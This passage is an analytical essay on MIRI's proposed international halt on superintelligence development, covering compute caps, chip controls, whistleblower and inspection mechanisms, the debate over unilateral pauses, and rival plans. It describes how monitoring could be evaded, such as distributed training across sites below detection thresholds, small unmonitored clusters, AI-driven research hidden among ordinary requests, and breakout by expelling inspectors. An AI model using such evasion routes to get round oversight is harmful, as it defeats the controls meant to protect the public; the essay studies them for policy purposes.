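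Scher lists 28 mechanisms that might help. He ranks whistleblowers first for finding secret projects and suggests paying them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also station auditors inside AI companies, have AI systems review the companies' code, obtain international search warrants or run sting operations. Some of these ideas are weak. Scher includes polygraphs but acknowledges that scientists have not established their reliability. He models the warrants partly on the Chemical Weapons Convention's surprise inspections, which no country has ever requested.

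The list is fairly convincing for a company like OpenAI, where many employees would know about a violation and any of them could report it, but less so for five people with a few chips. Scher thinks researchers with so few resources would make progress slowly or not at all, unless they found a new approach to AI.

The ban also threatens free inquiry. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that better algorithms would otherwise defeat any limit on computation. They point to earlier American restrictions. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret as soon as someone creates it, even at a private company. It remains unsettled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb, before the Supreme Court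 could rule. The United States also used arms export rules to hold back private work on cryptography until 1996. Those restrictions lasted for years in a democracy, but nuclear weapons research was largely a government activity, whereas companies and universities around the world already know how to do AI research.

To enforce the agreement, governments could also interview researchers and track their employment. The book's treaty would have inspectors track their whereabouts too, but the November draft omits this. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse such powers, but say the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of ASI. This is a strong answer for people who expect ASI soon, but those who don't would get very little in return for accepting the surveillance.

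### Would the draft still be enough?

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed their plan would be technically sufficient to prevent ASI "if implemented today". They warned that advances in AI could weaken the plan, and there have been many advances since then.

If algorithmic efficiency has tripled in the past year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP now achieves what took 3 × 10^24 FLOP when the draft came out. The larger figure is the size of the run that produced DeepSeek-V3, which the draft placed near the state of the art in August 2025. To be as strict as before, the cap would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP and the cluster limit to about five chips. Negotiators could change both numbers quickly, but five-chip clusters would be hard to find.

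AI that does AI research is a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before such systems existed, because governments would otherwise have to control the running of finished models (inference) as well as training. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up the creation of ASI much, so the draft lets people keep using them.

In his 2026 paper, Scher describes a different situation, in which AI companies are trying to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers. People remain important to the process, but he thinks the balance will probably shift considerably toward AI within the next several years. By the time an agreement takes force, he expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, "perhaps all of it".

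The draft would become hard to enforce well before AI did all of the research. If governments signed it today, existing models would remain legal to use, including any that are good at AI research. Inspectors would have to pick out requests to improve a training algorithm from an enormous number of others, such as requests to fix a website.

AI systems that do research are also harder to detect than people, especially small models that run on consumer hardware, though monitoring them raises fewer legal objections. Scher's mechanisms include checking model outputs for signs of restricted research and limiting chips to running approved models. His estimate that effort would fall to 1 to 10 percent depends on people fearing prison, so it mostly doesn't apply to research by AI.

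MIRI has not changed the draft's numbers in response, and its May 2026 summary of the agreement repeats them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes its newer thinking, which appears in papers for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In one, Barnett warns that governments could lose the ability to restrict AI if they wait, partly because developers may release models that can automate AI research. In another, Robi Rahman simulated training across many linked sites, each too small to trigger monitoring. In the simulation, a developer with less than $4 billion of hardware could exceed 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the draft's cap. He concludes that compute limits also need chip tracking, whistleblower programs and limits on unregistered hardware.

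If inspectors can't tell what a data center's chips are doing, the draft's fallback is to switch them off. That could stop AI research in declared data centers, but not on small clusters that nobody has declared. It would also end many of the AI services people now use, and keeping those services is one of the main benefits the draft offers to countries that join.

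## Whether a halt would let more countries and companies catch up

MIRI agrees that a halt by one country would let others catch up, and instead defends a halt that covers nearly everyone. In a reply about countries that stay outside an agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team calls a halt by the leading country alone "most likely insufficient", because the runner-up "will simply catch up and then continue development as before".

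### How long the lead is

In their draft, Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a follower would need six months to match the best existing models if the United States paused alone, and a couple of years if it paused jointly with China. They cite Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, for both figures. They say it is unclear how much longer the follower would then need to build ASI.

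More recent statements suggest that the gap has narrowed, though they don't give it in months. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Chinese companies were rapidly closing it through unauthorized distillation, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). In December 2025, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the Senate that China "meaningfully lags only on compute", above all on making AI chips in large numbers (Chhabra, 2025). Anthropic has also said that democracies could have a commanding lead in 2028 if the United States tightens its chip controls and disrupts distillation, but that China could be close to the frontier if it doesn't. All three statements come from a company that sells the models being copied and is asking for the controls, so they are weak evidence about the size of the gap.

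Opinions differ on how much followers' progress depends on copying the leaders. An unnamed American official told Reuters in November 2026 that Washington considers distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the leader paused, a company that mostly copies could draw level but would then have nobody left to copy, so it might take much longer to pull ahead. A company that relies on its own research would overtake the leader without that delay.

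Whether the leader slows down or stops, the most time it can gain before a follower catches up is the length of its lead. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction p of its former pace, while the follower carries on as before. The follower catches up after L / (1 − p) months, when the leader is L months behind its old schedule. With a six-month lead, a full stop can last six months and half speed can last a year, but both give the leader six extra months for safety work. To gain more, it has to slow the follower as well.

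### The dispute over stopping alone

In autumn 2026, people who all feared ASI argued over whether to spend that lead at once. Scott Alexander coined the name SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", for the view that careful companies and countries must stop even if others race on, and that worried employees should quit. He thinks it would ruin his fallback plan of spending the careful companies' lead on safety later. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) agrees, on the grounds that precautions cost money and time, and only a company with a lead can afford them. If the leaders paused, he expects the trailing companies to catch up and everyone to take more risks. (The startup Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says that his views are independent.)

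None of this is an objection to a global halt. In a later reply, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says his first choice is that "everyone including governments agree on a mutual pause". His earlier dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, makes fun of the confusion between a mutual pause and a unilateral one. A supporter keeps proposing that the United States and China stop training new models together, and an opponent keeps answering that China would race ahead. The exasperated supporter would rather discuss the real difficulties, that China might refuse to sign or might sign and cheat.

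Alexander's critics defended a more limited kind of lone pause. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving describes a company that stops its frontier training on terms it sets itself, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) also disputes that companies would more easily promise to pause on condition that others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions, which companies seldom do. His plan limits the damage from catch-up, since a company with a six-month lead that ends its pause after two months would still be four months ahead.

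In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably won't happen and that much of humanity's chance of survival lies in the fallback. But he expects, without being sure, that reasonable calls to stop would on balance help the fallback too. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects to the fallback itself. He thinks a plan to build dangerous AI first because one's own side is more responsible would turn out much the same as an openly nationalist race. He asks how the world would look if everyone behaved that way. Those who are behind in the race have as much right as the leaders to think themselves responsible.

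The fallback also requires a lead to use up. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic's lead to end up being less than a month. If that is right, the company would give up little by pausing now but would also gain little.

Yudkowsky came closest to addressing a lone halt in his 2023 remark about reassuring China if the United States went first. His colleague Rob Bensinger was more direct, calling a voluntary, temporary moratorium "an obviously good idea" that would not improve the odds of survival much by itself. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, he responded to the claim that no company or country could credibly announce a halt alone, and thought "not credible" was too strong. He seems to value a lone pause as a step toward a general one, which is close to Irving's position.

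### MIRI's case for a halt that covers everyone

A halt that binds every developer would stop the followers along with the leaders, but only while nearly everyone obeys. Whether others could catch up therefore depends on what MIRI proposes to do about those who don't.

The proposal relies mainly on controlling chips. The industry depends on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines, as well as on Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, and on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which dominate the market for the fast memory inside them. The MIRI team thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies joined, no outside country could realistically make state-of-the-art chips. Chips that outsiders already own would wear out or become obsolete. Members would keep their own chips at monitored sites, partly so that outsiders couldn't use them remotely.

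The evidence for this step is good. Few companies can make the equipment, and China has struggled to copy it despite having a large industry and strong reasons to try. But the step depends on China joining the coalition. If China stayed out, the main country outside it would be one that already makes AI chips and has some of the world's best AI researchers.

MIRI also argues that delaying an agreement is more dangerous than delaying frontier development. Each year without an agreement, more AI chips spread to more places and better algorithms make each chip more useful. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably didn't exist, but that governments might build them once they saw what ASI could mean for their power. The spread of chips and the gains in efficiency are well documented, while the secret facilities are a reasonable guess. The argument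 is a good reason to doubt that followers would stay behind if nobody halted. But it supports registering chips soon more than it supports stopping all progress, since governments could register chips without a halt.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that leaders who understood ASI wouldn't want to win the race. They suspect that people who expect cheating have in mind a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance that everyone dies. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they concede that some country might be reckless enough to try at those odds. But they think ASI would almost certainly kill everyone, and that nobody would race toward that. They point out that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons against its enemies, because it doesn't want to be destroyed.

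This step depends almost entirely on accepting their view of the risk. It also fits badly with another MIRI argument. Scher and colleagues say a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to motivate a halt. Perhaps it should, but 10 percent is far closer to the 5 percent risk that a reckless leader might take than to certain death. A government that accepted the 10 percent figure might sign the agreement and still reasonably worry that another would take the risk.

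If a country defies the halt, MIRI would use sanctions, then cyberattacks, then the seizure or disabling of hardware, with military force as a last resort. The precedents are mixed. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. Other countries have repeatedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, and the United States bombed it in June 2025. These cases are decent evidence that powerful countries will act against proliferation, but much weaker evidence that they will succeed. MIRI wants at least as many countries to join its agreement as joined the nuclear treaty, but India, Israel and Pakistan never signed that treaty and all three have nuclear weapons. The world has survived those exceptions, but MIRI believes it wouldn't survive even one country building ASI.

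### Outsiders and breakout

The MIRI team acknowledges that states outside the agreement could cause several problems. They could host research that members had secretly moved abroad, or attract some of the few people able to advance frontier AI. Their companies could undercut competitors that have to pay for compliance, and would then lobby their own governments to stay out of the agreement. Monitoring these states also costs money, and the earliest members would pay most of it.

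MIRI's proposal would offer member countries supervised computing power for approved uses and help poorer countries pay for monitoring. Members would refuse to import AI services from countries that stayed out. The research ban would also apply abroad, so a scientist who moved to another country to continue banned work could face arrest. These incentives would probably bring in most countries that depend on American or Chinese trade. They would have less effect on a government that wanted ASI for its own survival and was already under sanctions, as North Korea is.

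Such a state could also keep improving its algorithms until the few chips it had were enough. The MIRI team admits this but thinks it "would take many years of research by a compute-poor rogue state". Suppose the state has one-hundredth of the chips it needs. If efficiency triples each year, research makes up the difference in 4.2 years. If efficiency rises by a factor of 1.3 a year, it takes nearly 18. "Many years" is therefore plausible only if a shortage of chips also slows research. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest savings appear in large runs, which suggests that it would. AI systems that can do research would help the state considerably, especially if it had downloaded them before the halt began. If the state published its methods, people inside the coalition could use them to build dangerous AI on small, unmonitored clusters.

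Members could be more dangerous than outsiders because they hold most of the chips. The draft lets them keep running those chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this shortens breakout time, the time in which a country could build ASI before others stopped it.

With the chips in place, a country that expelled its inspectors and took back 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap, in about 12 days by running them at half their top speed. That may or may not be enough for ASI, and a serious attempt would also need many experiments, so other countries would probably have months to respond. The draft calls for any country that withdraws to spend 12 months helping to neutralize its large clusters, but a country racing to build ASI would be very unlikely to wait that long. Inspections at 24 hours' notice could expose the attempt quickly. Deciding how to respond would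 be harder, particularly if the country was the United States or China.

If one member broke the agreement and began racing, the others might conclude that they couldn't stop it. The MIRI team concedes that those members may then abandon the agreement and race too, using chips that are still installed and working. This is the most serious form of the catch-up objection, because the halt would have brought the competitors closer together before the race resumed. MIRI replies that strong verification and determined governments would be enough, but it offers little evidence that governments would be that determined.

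### Whether governments would agree

Scher and colleagues say that governments are not yet willing to sign the agreement they propose. They suggest starting with less demanding measures, such as openness about AI projects and shared work on verification, and adding binding commitments as concern grows. Arms control has often developed this way. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which may be the start of such a process.

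A large coalition would make it easier to get more countries to sign. Most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States or China, and would find it expensive to refuse both. Neither the United States nor China depends on a stronger country in this way, so the coalition does little to explain why those two would join. Building the coalition in stages also takes years, and MIRI's warning about delay applies to each stage. If talks over openness last three years, inspectors will have more chips to find when they arrive, and will have to worry about smaller clusters.

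### How rival plans deal with catch-up

Several people who take the risk seriously prefer alternatives to a halt. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" would slow and steer AI development. Developers who complied would keep advancing, so their lead would shrink more slowly than under a halt. MIRI objects that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so officials couldn't know how far AI development could safely go.

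*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence. Any country that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect them to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with strikes on its data centers. In MIRI's proposal, sabotage follows the failure of an agreement, whereas here the threat of it is the main restraint. A follower that catches up is less of a problem under this plan, because a rival of similar strength can be deterred too. But deterrence works only on projects that other countries can find, so, like MIRI's inspections, it would weaken if dangerous AI came to need only a few chips.

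The plan with the most support inside the industry is to slow down without stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked AI companies to take enough time to make their models safe. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace on September 12. Amodei wants independent evaluators working inside the companies, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

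A year or two is longer than the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues estimated, so the democracies couldn't gain that much time by slowing down alone. Amodei would keep export controls on chips, which hold China back while American companies slow down, and also seek China's cooperation. MIRI would use chip controls too, but with China helping to enforce them against everyone else. China has an obvious reason to prefer that arrangement, but it would have to give up its own chance of building ASI, and the United States would have to give up its lead.
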